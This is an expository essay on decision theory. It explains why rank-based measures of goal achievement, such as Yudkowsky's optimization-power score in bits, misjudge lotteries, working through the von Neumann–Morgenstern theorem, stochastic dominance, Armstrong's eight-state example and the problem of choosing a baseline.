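# Why rank-based scores of goal achievement fail when outcomes are uncertain

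## Outcomes, lotteries, and what a preference ordering leaves out

A rank-based score of goal achievement measures how well an agent did by how high the outcome ranks in the agent's own order of preference. If the agent brought about the second best of eight possible outcomes, the score is "second best of eight", or a number computed from that. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the best-known score of this kind to measure how strongly a system steers the world towards the outcomes it prefers.

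Rank-based scores are attractive because anyone can compute them from the order in which an agent ranks the possible results, without knowing how much better the agent finds one result than the next. But when the agent is unsure what its action will bring about, it has to choose between gambles, and a ranking of results usually does not determine which of two gambles is better. Explaining exactly what the ranking leaves out requires a few terms from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

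An *outcome* is one fully specified way things can turn out. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best, allowing ties, but doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. A certain outcome also counts as a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome.

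We can assign numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. If the numbers represent only the ranking, they are an *ordinal utility*, and any other numbers that keep the same order work equally well. In an example from the textbook chapter *Utilities*, two readers, Alice and Bob, choose among four books. Alice gives them 4, 3, 3 and 1, and Bob gives them 4, 2, 2 and 1. As ordinal utilities, the two lists are equivalent, because both rank the first book highest, the next two equal and the last lowest. Bob's lower numbers for the middle two don't show that he values them less than Alice does.

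A *cardinal utility* contains more information than a ranking. Its zero and unit are still set by convention, as on a thermometer, but ratios of differences are meaningful, so we can say that the step from the worst book to the middle ones is twice the step from there to the best. Multiplying the utility by a positive number and adding a constant (a *positive affine transformation*) preserves these ratios, while squaring it or taking its logarithm changes them.

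The difference matters once someone takes an average. Lotteries are usually valued by their *expected utility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability given the act times its utility. Changing the utilities while preserving their order can change which lottery has the higher average. Daniel Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who proposed valuing gambles this way in 1738, thought that the value of money to a person grows with the logarithm of wealth. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, illustrates the proposal with a wager at even odds between gaining $21,000 and losing $20,000. The average gain is $500, so an agent whose utility is simply dollars takes the bet. An agent with $100,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth declines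 it, because the average of log 121,000 and log 80,000 is less than log 100,000 (121 × 80 = 9,680, which is less than 100 × 100 = 10,000). With a fortune above $420,000, this agent would accept. Yet both agents prefer more money to less when the amounts are certain. A commenter on the forum post *How to measure optimisation power* gave the same pair of goals, dollars and log dollars, as a case where two agents share one ranking of solutions. Another replied that this holds only for certain results, because the two agents would rank lotteries differently.

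### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Many nineteenth-century economists treated utility as a quantity of satisfaction that could in principle be measured. Their successors in the ordinalist movement, Vilfredo Pareto among them, dropped the quantity and kept only the ranking. The textbook chapter *Preference* connects the movement with positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless if nobody could verify or refute it. Claims about amounts of inner satisfaction were easy to dismiss on that view. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced cardinal utility without appealing to satisfaction. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked what follows if those preferences are consistent.

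The lecture notes *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2018) state the theorem with four conditions. In plain words:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: an agent who prefers L to M also prefers a coin toss between L and some third lottery N to a coin toss between M and N, and the same goes for a coin with any bias.
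- Continuity, or the Archimedean condition: if L is better than M and M better than N, then a gamble between L and N beats M when the chance of L is close enough to one, and loses to M when it is close enough to zero.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another if and only if its expected utility is higher. If two functions u and u′ both represent the agent in this way, then u′ = a·u + b for some constant b and some positive a, so the agent's preferences fix everything about the utilities except the zero and the unit. The forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several ways to score goal achievement, concludes from this that only ratios of utility differences are real, and that a score is suspect if it changes when someone rescales the utilities.

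The usual defence of independence imagines that the coin is tossed first. On tails the agent gets N whichever gamble it picked, so only heads can make a difference, and on heads the choice is between L and M. The defence of continuity is weaker. Fishburn calls it more a concession to the real number system than a demand of rationality, since it stops one outcome from being infinitely better than another. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red but would not give up even the smallest chance of immortality to get them. Such a person violates continuity, and describing their preferences takes a pair of utility functions, the second used only to break ties in the first. People also violate independence in experiments. Fishburn, in the survey *Expected utility*, cites a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put to 94 respondents,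 most of whom made choices that violated it. Relaxing these conditions does not help a score built on rankings, because more ways of ordering lotteries then fit a given ranking of outcomes, and the ranking determines even less.

The procedure in *Utilities* obtains utility numbers using only questions about gambles. Suppose Alice likes A best, then B, then C. We offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery with 50 tickets for A and 50 for C. If she takes B, we replace some of the C tickets with A tickets and ask again. If she takes the lottery, we replace some of the A tickets with C tickets. Suppose she finds the two options equally good when the lottery has 75 tickets for A and 25 for C. If we set the utility of A at 1 and C at 0, then B has utility 0.75. The same preferences would put B at 6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

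The same method works with more outcomes. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent finds that outcome as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The four conditions guarantee that there is exactly one such probability. They also explain why a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a lottery gives Alice A or B at even odds. Since B is as good to her as a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, independence permits replacing B with that gamble. The lottery then becomes a gamble between A and C in which the chance of A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, which is the lottery's expected utility. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers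 the lottery that gives the higher chance of the best.

The procedure gives no way to compare one person with another. Bob may also be indifferent at 75 tickets, but he would give the same answers about lotteries whether his favourite book delighted him or merely bored him less than the others.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires only a ranking, with no judgements about how much better anything is, which is why the economist William Baumol, whom Fishburn quotes, called the result "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". But the ranking is of lotteries. As *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* stresses, the set of prizes stays fixed and the preference order is over probability distributions on it. With eight outcomes and no ties, a ranking of the outcomes is one of 40,320 possible arrangements. A ranking of the lotteries over them contains that arrangement and six real numbers, one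 for each outcome between the worst and the best. Each number is the chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, that the person would consider exactly as good as getting the intermediate outcome for certain. The ranking of outcomes tells us only that these numbers increase from worse outcomes to better ones. If we know only that Alice prefers A to B and B to C, we cannot tell whether she would give up B for a 75% chance of A and otherwise C, or for a 5% chance, or only for a 99% chance.

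Economists argued for decades over what the resulting numbers measure. "Cardinal utility" had earlier meant strength of preference, so that $40 lay midway between $0 and $100 for a person to whom the step from $0 to $40 mattered as much as the step from $40 to $100. The von Neumann–Morgenstern midpoint is the sum that the person finds as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100, and a cautious person may name less than $40 while feeling the same about the two steps. According to the history in Bouyssou and Vansnick's *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented a rival theory of risk in Paris in 1952, always maintained that any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that existed had to coincide with strength of preference. Leonard Savage denied that strength of preference existed, or at least that it could be determined. Duncan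 Luce and Howard Raiffa answered that the two functions represent different kinds of judgement and have no reason to match. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject Allais's proof and show that the two coincide only if an even-odds mixture of any two lotteries lies exactly halfway between them in strength of preference, which none of the four conditions requires. The case against rank scores doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because it requires only that utilities describe how an agent trades one chance against another, and even an agent with no sense of intensity has to choose between gambles.

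### What an ordering of outcomes does settle

A ranking of outcomes settles the comparison between two lotteries, without utilities, only when one *stochastically dominates* the other. This means that the first lottery gives at least as high a chance as the second of an outcome at least as good as each level of the ranking, and a higher chance for some level. Every agent with that ranking who meets the four conditions then prefers the first lottery. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst dominates one with a 50% chance of each, whatever the size of the stakes.

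The proof is short. Number the outcomes from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, and leave ties aside. For a lottery L, write Lₖ for its chance of delivering xₖ or something better. Write gₖ for the utility gap between xₖ and the outcome just below it. Every lottery is sure of at least x₁, climbs the first gap with probability L₂, climbs the next with probability L₃, and so on up, which gives

EU(L) = u(x₁) + g₂L₂ + g₃L₃ + … + gₙLₙ.

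Subtracting the same expression for a second lottery M leaves

EU(L) − EU(M) = g₂(L₂ − M₂) + g₃(L₃ − M₃) + … + gₙ(Lₙ − Mₙ).

An ordering of the outcomes requires every gap to be positive but doesn't restrict its size. If L dominates M, none of the differences Lₖ − Mₖ is negative and at least one is positive, so L has the higher expected utility whatever the gaps are. If the two lotteries differ and neither dominates, there is a level k at which L has the better chance and a level j at which M does. Suppose every gap is 1 except the one at k, which is larger than n/(Lₖ − Mₖ). The term for k then exceeds n, and the remaining n − 2 terms add up to at least −(n − 2), so L has the higher expected utility. If instead the gap at j is the large one, exceeding n/(Mⱼ − Lⱼ), M has the higher expected utility by the same argument. Both utility functions increase from x₁ to xₙ, so they order the outcomes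 the same way, but they rank L and M oppositely.

Alex Altair, who writes on the theory of optimization, gave an example in the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. An agent ranks five states from A (worst) to E (best), and is currently in C. It can choose either a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E.

| Chance of reaching | 30% B, 70% D | 40% A, 60% E |
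|---|---|---|
| B or better | 100% | 60% |
| C or better | 70% | 60% |
| D or better | 70% | 60% |
| E | 0% | 60% |

The first lottery is ahead on three rows and behind on the last, so neither dominates. If the five states have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the lotteries have equal expected utility: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 for the first, and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the second. If E's utility is 5 instead, the second lottery's expected utility rises to 3.0, and it is better than the first. If E's utility is 3.5, still half a unit above D's, the second lottery's expected utility falls to 2.1, and it is worse. The ranking of the states is the same in all three cases. Altair concluded that the agent cannot decide without some numerical measure of how much better E is than D.

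Altair also wanted to separate optimization from agency. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its error, follows the slope downwards, and natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out. Neither has to weigh one gamble against another. An agent that can foresee the odds does have to, and on Altair's view that is why agents need utility functions while optimization needs only an ordering. Someone in the same discussion questioned whether the agent has to, since it could blend the two distributions and sample from the blend without ever deciding which is better. The reply seems right about acting, since an agent can always do something, but it helps less with scoring what the agent did. If the agent ends up with the first lottery, a measure of achievement has to place it above the second, below it or level with it, and the ordering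 of the five states supports none of the three. Some rules, such as comparing medians, compare lotteries by the ordering alone, but any such rule that goes beyond dominance will contradict the preferences of some agents with that same ordering.

### Eight equally likely states

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used a small example to criticise Yudkowsky's score. There are eight possible states of the world, X0 to X7, and the agent gives them utilities 0 to 7. If the agent did not act, each state would have probability 1/8. These probabilities form the *baseline distribution*, the standard for measuring what the agent achieved. The average utility of the baseline is 3.5.

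The ranking here is the order of the labels. The utilities add even spacing, which the calibration procedure defines through the agent's choices: this agent is indifferent between X4 for certain and a 4/7 chance of X7 with X0 otherwise. A second agent with the same ranking might give up X4 only for a 99% chance of X7. The first agent is also indifferent between X5 for certain and an even chance of X3 or X7, since both are worth 5 to it. If X7 were worth 8 to it, the gamble would average 5.5 and the agent would prefer it to X5. It would prefer X5 if X7 were worth 6.5, because the gamble would then average 4.75.

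Most pairs of lotteries are like this. If we draw two lotteries over the eight states at random, with every possible lottery equally likely, the chance that either dominates the other is exactly one in four. The eight differences between the two lotteries' probabilities must add up to zero, and one lottery dominates when the running total of these differences never changes sign. If we arrange the differences in a circle and start adding at any of them, exactly one starting point keeps the running total positive all the way round and exactly one keeps it negative. All eight starting points are equally likely, so the chance is 2/8. With n states it is 2/n, so a finer description of the world leaves a larger share of comparisons open. With a hundred states, the ranking settles only one random pair in fifty.

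Even a good result can be better or worse than the baseline, depending on the utilities. Suppose the agent secures X5, the third best of eight states. If the utilities run from 0 to 7, X5 is a clear gain, worth 5 against a baseline average of 3.5. But a certain X5 does not dominate the baseline, which carries a one-in-four chance of X6 or X7. If X7 is worth 20 and the other utilities stay the same, the baseline averages 41/8, or 5.125, so an agent that exchanges it for a certain X5 is slightly worse off in expectation, by its own preferences. Yudkowsky's optimization power, the negative base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well, is about 1.4 bits for X5 in both cases.

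## Yudkowsky's rank score for a certain outcome

Yudkowsky first described the score in a September 2008 blog post, *Optimization*, and developed it over the following month. *Aiming at the Target* represents every possible outcome as a point on a circular target, with better outcomes nearer the centre and equally good ones on the same ring. An agent's actions hit one point, and the score depends on how much of the target is at least as close to the centre as that point.

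To compute it, we take the agent's preference ordering, count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and divide by the number of all outcomes. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes).

Each halving of the share adds one bit, so a result that only one outcome in a million can match gets about 20 bits.

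Counting gives every outcome the same weight, and it doesn't work for outcomes that vary continuously. The general version replaces the count with the baseline distribution P:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

The probability in this formula is the chance that things would have turned out at least this well without the agent. In Armstrong's example, each of the eight states has a baseline probability of 1/8, so the two formulas agree.

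| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X5 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| X3 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X2 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 8/8 | 0 |

The utilities of these states rise in equal steps, but the score rises by 0.19 bits from X0 to X1 and by 1 bit from X6 to X7. This spacing comes from the logarithm and would be the same whatever the agent's utilities were. The score also can't go below zero, so an agent that reliably brings about the worst state gets 0 bits.

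The formula appeared in biology five years before Yudkowsky's version. According to *Living is information processing* (2012), Szostak defined the "functional information" of a gene in 2003 as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random sequence encodes a molecule exceeding a given degree of function. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* explains that the function can be anything from an enzyme's efficiency to stability. Yudkowsky's version replaces the degree of function with an agent's preference ordering.

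### What the score was for

Yudkowsky wanted to measure how surprising a result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was at work. A weak player facing the chess champion Garry Kasparov can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that Kasparov will win. If random moves would beat this player once in a million games, Kasparov's win carries about 20 bits of surprise for an onlooker who thinks his moves are random, and almost none for one who knows he is playing. *Measuring Optimization Power* concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer.

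A commenter on that post compared this reasoning to the misuse of p-values in statistics. The score is based on the probability of doing at least this well without an optimizer, whereas a Bayesian compares the probability of the actual result if an optimizer is present to its probability if none is. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct. A high score shows that chance is a poor explanation, but whether an optimizer is a better one depends on what we expect optimizers to achieve.

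The ordering also has to come from something other than the result. After 30 coin flips, we could imagine a mind that wanted exactly the string that came up, and the string would score 30 bits under that mind's preferences. Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what the system does. Specifying a wish for one particular string takes about as many bits as specifying the string, so it doesn't shorten the description. But "Kasparov wants to win" is a short description that helps predict thousands of games.

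Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he regards as *efficient* optimization. *Optimization* suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimization power than Einstein without becoming any cleverer.

### Why an ordering seemed enough

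An observer who sees only what happened can compute the score from a ranking of outcomes. Utilities become relevant when we ask which gambles the agent would prefer, and *Aiming at the Target* notes that we then also have to attribute a probability distribution to the agent or its environment. Yudkowsky accepted that judging plans by their uncertain consequences requires a utility function, but scoring a single known outcome seemed not to require one.

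Without utilities, we also don't have to choose a zero and a unit. X6 would get 2 bits whether we gave it a utility of 6, 60, or −1 (measuring down from X7). The forum post *Optimisation Measures* confirms that rescaling or shifting the utilities never changes the score. Cubing them doesn't change it either, because the order stays the same.

The same post points out that the score can jump. Suppose the agent achieves X6 while the utility it assigns to X5 gradually rises from 5 to 6. X6 still scores 2 bits when the utility of X5 is 5.9, or even 5.999. When X5 reaches 6, the two states tie, so three of the eight states are at least as good as the one achieved, and the score drops by more than a quarter, to 1.42 bits. Yet the change in preference that causes this drop is so small that it would affect almost none of the agent's choices.

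### Adding up independent tasks

Suppose an agent works on two unrelated tasks and gets a result in the top quarter on one (2 bits) and in the top eighth on the other (3 bits). If the two baselines are independent, the chance of doing at least as well on both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits, the sum of the two scores. Entropy in physics is also additive, so a physicist can describe an isolated box's entropy without considering the rest of the universe. Additivity would similarly let us score an agent on one task without considering the other.

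The sum is exact, however, only if "at least as good" means at least as good on each task separately. An ordering of the combined results also has to rank a gain on one task against a loss on the other. For example, suppose an agent that cares about total utility gets X6 in one copy of the eight-state example and X7 in a second, for a total of 13. Three of the 64 possible pairs do at least as well: the pair it got, the same pair reversed, and X7 in both. The score is log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, while adding the two separate scores gives 5. Weighing the tasks differently doesn't remove the problem. For addition to work, "X6 then X7" and "X7 then X6" would each need exactly two pairs at least as good, itself and the double X7. But one of them must rank at least as high as the other, so the other has at least three. If the agent gets X7 in both copies, the scores add up without error, to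 6 bits.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* found it odd that a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight positions gets 3 bits for solving it once and 6 bits for solving it twice, though it is no better at puzzles the second time. The reader suggested calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "power" for what the machine can be expected to do on a single run.

### How the outcome space and the baseline set the score

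Armstrong, crediting the point to a commenter named Tim Tyler, imagined an agent that has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller ones. It prints 0. If the printer can print numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outcomes and the score is about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the agent still prints 0, but the score is about 66 bits. Tyler's own example was a program that compresses the human genome. The task is probably just as hard whether we search among programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But the larger space contains roughly 2^(72 billion) times as many programs, so the best program's score rises by about 72 billion bits.

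The same dependence is explicit when materials scientists use the formula. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) uses the score to describe how rare a working material is within a stated design space of N configurations, where an essentially unique configuration scores log₂ N. The score is useful for comparing materials within one design space, but a comparison across two spaces partly reflects differences between the spaces themselves.

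Infinite outcome spaces cause a different problem. A reader objected that if an agent names a natural number and prefers larger ones, every answer scores zero. If the agent names a million, fewer than a million numbers are worse and infinitely many are at least as good, so the share of outcomes at least as good is 1. Replacing the count with a baseline probability distribution can give a positive score, but the score then depends heavily on which distribution we choose. If the baseline chance of reaching n or more is 1/n, the answer "one million" gets about 20 bits. If that chance halves with each successive number, the same answer gets 999,999 bits.

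So the baseline has to be right, and it is hard to say what would make it right. Counting outcomes is plainly wrong in some cases. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described an ordering with "the laws of physics continue to hold" at the top and a vast number of ways of breaking them below. If we count outcomes, anything gets a very high optimization score under that ordering. If the baseline is what would have happened anyway, the score is zero, which is correct.

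Such a baseline is easy to imagine for a machine in a room. Another comment in that discussion describes a tidying robot whose owner thinks there is one chance in 2,048 that the room would be tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and gets 11 bits. If the owner had put the chance at one in a million, the same work would have earned about 20 bits. Critics found it odd that a measure of what a system does should depend on somebody's beliefs. The commenter replied that we could instead run a controlled experiment, leaving the same messy room once with the robot and once without it. That works for robots and rooms, but estimating a probability of one in a million would take millions of rooms without a robot.

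Altair's 2012 post *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* raised a harder version of the problem, which is how to define the world "in the absence of" an optimizer. We could imagine that its matter is gone, that the matter is there but inactive, or that the optimizer never existed. Any of these is difficult to imagine for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise, so that an AI with a one-gigabit network connection would be compared with every signal it could have sent, all equally likely. Altair answered that random output is often destructive. A car with random steering jerks about and hits things, so a car that stays parked with nobody at the controls would be counted as achieving something by comparison.

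*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 critique, makes the choice of baseline explicit. It fixes a reference agent, which may be one that does nothing, and takes the baseline from what happens when that agent acts in the same environment. This gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the reference agent and the time at which to measure the outcome, but it also assumes we know where the agent ends and the environment begins. The essay *Meaning & Agency*, which a commenter on *Optimisation Measures* quotes, illustrates the problem with Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport through streets you don't know. The baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction, but you actually believe the friend will get you there whichever way the car turns. To construct the baseline, you have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while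 remembering everything else, so you must already have identified the agent whose power you wanted to measure.

### Rare results and good results

Even with an agreed baseline, the score measures how rare a result is, not how valuable it is. Armstrong made this complaint in *How to measure optimisation power* (May 2012), before he constructed the eight-state example. He argued that there is no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

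Commenters replied that this was a feature. If a solution is far rarer but barely better, little improvement is possible in that direction, and the AI is not at fault. One commenter gave an example in which solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is a sound defence of the definition, since Yudkowsky had set out to measure surprise. But it also confirms Armstrong's point, because working out how much an agent has gained, or how much damage it could do, also requires the relation between rarity and value, which the ordering doesn't contain.

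Altair showed that, even when the outcome is certain, this score ignores how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent achieves X6. It has missed very little if X7 is worth 7, but nearly everything if X7 is worth 7,000. If instead X0 is worth −7,000, avoiding it was most of what there was to achieve. The score is 2 bits in all three cases.

A rare outcome is also not necessarily hard to achieve. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two goals for filling a file of ten million bits. Only two files have all their bits the same, so producing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more files are pleasant songs in MP3 format, so producing one of those scores lower, although it is much harder to do. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. For a searcher that tries files at random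 and learns only whether each one passes, the first task is harder. On this view, how impressive people find a solution is a more complicated notion that builds on optimization power.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes a closely related measure of how far a system raises the probability of futures that are rare under a passive baseline but valid, where valid may mean physically possible, coherent or functional. The separate validity condition is needed because random noise also produces improbable events. Yudkowsky's score handles noise through the ordering, which gives X0 no bits even though it is as improbable as X7. If the valid futures are X6 and X7, a system that always reaches one of them raises their probability from 1/4 to 1. That is a fractional increase of 3, and the base-2 logarithm of 3 + 1 is 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score for X6. Chattopadhyay's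 measure, too, gives equal credit for every valid future, even if some are much better than others.

The exchange about dollars and log dollars, under Armstrong's first post, began as a partial defence of the complaint. Going from $1 million to $2 million is a thousand times the gain of going from $1,000 to $2,000 for an agent that values dollars, but the two gains are equal for an agent that values the logarithm of dollars. "A tiny bit better" therefore means different things to the two agents. They still rank all certain sums alike and, with the same baseline, get the same score for each, so the only difference between them is in how they rank gambles.

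## Averaging rank scores over a lottery

Yudkowsky's formula scores one outcome at a time, but when an agent is unsure what its action will bring about, the action amounts to a lottery over outcomes. The natural extension, the *averaging rule*, is to score every possible outcome and average the scores, weighting each by its probability.

The reader who wondered why a machine should get more bits for solving a puzzle twice proposed this rule. The puzzle has eight positions: six equally bad ones, a better one that scores 2 bits and a best one that scores 3. Suppose we watch the machine three times, and it stops twice at the second-best position and once at the best, for an average of 7/3 bits. If in the long run it reaches the best position 9,999 times in 10,000 and the second-best otherwise, those three runs were unlucky and 7/3 bits is too low. The reader suggested averaging over the probabilities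 of the machine's results, which gives 2.9999 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also defines the optimization power of an action as its expected number of bits.

The rule also limits how much credit an agent gets for luck. A reader of Armstrong's critique pointed out that buying a lottery ticket loses money on average, even if a particular buyer wins. Scoring only the outcome would give that buyer a great many bits, whereas scoring the purchase weights the jackpot by its tiny probability.

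Averaging bits has a precedent in information theory, where the surprise of a message is the negative logarithm of its probability and the average surprise is the entropy of the source. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that expected bits have the form of a cross-entropy, the average surprise of someone who expects one distribution when events follow another. Averaging works for measuring the average surprise of an onlooker who doesn't believe in the optimizer, but not for judging which of two lotteries is better for the agent.

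### An even chance of X4 or X7

Armstrong made this case in *Thoughts and problems with Eliezer's measure of optimization power* (2012). Suppose the agent can't guarantee any single state, and its best plan leads to X4 or X7 with equal probability. X4 scores 1 bit and X7 scores 3 bits.

Yudkowsky had compared optimization power to entropy, so Armstrong first tried combining the scores as if they were entropies. If a system is in one of two distinct, equally likely states, its entropy is the average of the two states' entropies, plus 1 bit because we don't know which state it is in. For the lottery, this gives 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as X7 for certain. That is absurd, because half the time the lottery gives the agent something worse than X7. An agent that does nothing would score even higher than one that secures the best state. It would get 4.09 bits, because the baseline's eight states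 have an average score of 1.09 bits and not knowing which of them will occur adds 3 more.

Without the extra bit, the averaging rule gives the lottery 2 bits, which ties it with X6. This is wrong for the agent in the example, since the lottery has an expected utility of 5.5 and X6 is worth 6. Armstrong made the error larger by changing the utilities. If X7 is worth ten trillion, the lottery is worth about five trillion, far more than X6. If we then raise X6 to ten trillion minus one, X6 is worth almost twice as much as the lottery. Neither change affects the order of the states, so X6 and the lottery still score 2 bits each.

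One reader objected that Armstrong was mixing preferences with utilities, and that we could have two kinds of optimization power, one based on each. This works when the outcome is certain. But when we average the preference-based scores over a lottery, we trade a chance of one outcome against a chance of another. To do that, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking gives only their order.

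Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had proposed expected bits in 2023, found a smaller counterexample later that year. It keeps the utilities fixed. Three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely in the baseline. One action guarantees the middle outcome. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as that one, so the action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. A second action gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome, which score 0 and log₂ 3, for an average of 0.792 bits. The second action scores higher, although its expected utility is 2 and the first action's is 3.

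The averaging rule can penalise an agent for improving on the baseline. In Armstrong's example, an agent that does nothing gets the baseline's average score of 1.09 bits. An agent that secures X4 gets only 1 bit, although X4 is worth 4 to it and the baseline is worth 3.5 on average.

### The concealed utility function

All these errors arise because the averaging rule is the expected utility formula with scores in place of utilities. It therefore ranks lotteries as an agent would if its utilities were the scores. Such an agent meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but its preferences usually differ from those of the agent we wanted to score. Since an agent's preferences between lotteries determine its utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, the two agents agree about every lottery only if the second agent's utilities are a positive affine transformation of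 the scores.

Applying the calibration procedure to both shows how much they differ. For the state in each row, the last two columns give the chance of X7 that would make each agent indifferent between that state and a lottery between X7 and X0.

| State | True utility | Concealed utility (bits) | Chance of X7, true agent | Chance of X7, concealed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
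| X1 | 1 | 0.19 | 14% | 6% |
| X2 | 2 | 0.42 | 29% | 14% |
| X3 | 3 | 0.68 | 43% | 23% |
| X4 | 4 | 1 | 57% | 33% |
| X5 | 5 | 1.42 | 71% | 47% |
| X6 | 6 | 2 | 86% | 67% |
| X7 | 7 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The step from X6 to X7 adds as many bits as the four steps from X0 to X4. The concealed agent is therefore indifferent between an even chance of X0 or X7 and an even chance of X4 or X6, since both average 1.5 bits. The true agent values the first lottery at 3.5 and the second at 5.

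Compared with the true agent, the concealed agent overvalues long shots. It would give up a certain X4 for any gamble that offers more than a one-in-three chance of X7 and otherwise gives X0. Describing the world in finer detail makes this worse. With a million equally likely outcomes, the best one scores about 20 bits, while an outcome that half of them match or exceed still scores 1 bit. A 5.1% chance of the best outcome and a 94.9% chance of the worst then has a higher average score than the middling outcome for certain, though for most goals that would be a terrible trade.

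For some agents, though, expected bits rank every lottery correctly. Suppose an agent's wealth without its efforts follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, so that the chance of having at least x dollars is e^(−x/1,000). Every additional $693 halves that chance and adds one bit. The score rises in proportion to dollars, so expected bits are right for an agent that values dollars. Now suppose the chance of having at least x dollars is 1,000/x, for any x above 1,000. Each doubling of wealth then adds one bit, so expected bits are right for an agent that values the logarithm of dollars. But an agent's baseline doesn't have to match what it wants, and if these two agents swapped baselines, expected bits would rank some lotteries incorrectly for both.

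### Position in the ranking

In the description that *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* quotes, Yudkowsky treats the logarithm in his score as optional, so we could also use the share itself or its reciprocal. When the outcome is certain, the choice is a matter of convenience, because all three versions put the outcomes in the same order. But when we average the scores over lotteries, the three versions can rank the lotteries differently.

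We can add two other rank scores to the comparison. An outcome's *position* is the number of outcomes below it, from 0 for X0 to 7 for X7. Its *percentile* is the baseline probability of getting an outcome no better than it, from 1/8 to 1.

| Rank score | X6 for certain | Even chance of X4 or X7 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the share | 4 | 5 | Lottery |
| Bits | 2 | 2 | Tie |
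| Position | 6 | 5.5 | X6 |
| Percentile | 87.5% | 81.25% | X6 |

Position and percentile agree with the true agent here, but only because Armstrong spaced the utilities evenly and made the states equally likely. If X7 is worth ten trillion, both scores are badly wrong because they still favour X6.

The Borda count is a voting method that uses position as its score. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Adding up the points treats every step in a voter's ranking as equally large, which can be a virtue in an election. The economist Eric Maskin defends the method in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). Kenneth Arrow had required that the result between two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin argues that this condition is too strict, partly because it makes a voting rule insensitive to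 how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* that under Maskin's weaker condition, the result may also depend on how many candidates each voter places between the two, because that number carries information.

The argument is somewhat convincing when the candidates are a reasonable sample of the possible ones. A voter who ranks six candidates between A and B probably cares more about the difference than one who ranks A and B next to each other. But the number of outcomes ranked between two others depends largely on how finely we choose to describe the world. If we divide X5 into a version where it rains and a version where it doesn't, X6 and X7 each move up a place, even if the agent hardly cares about the weather.

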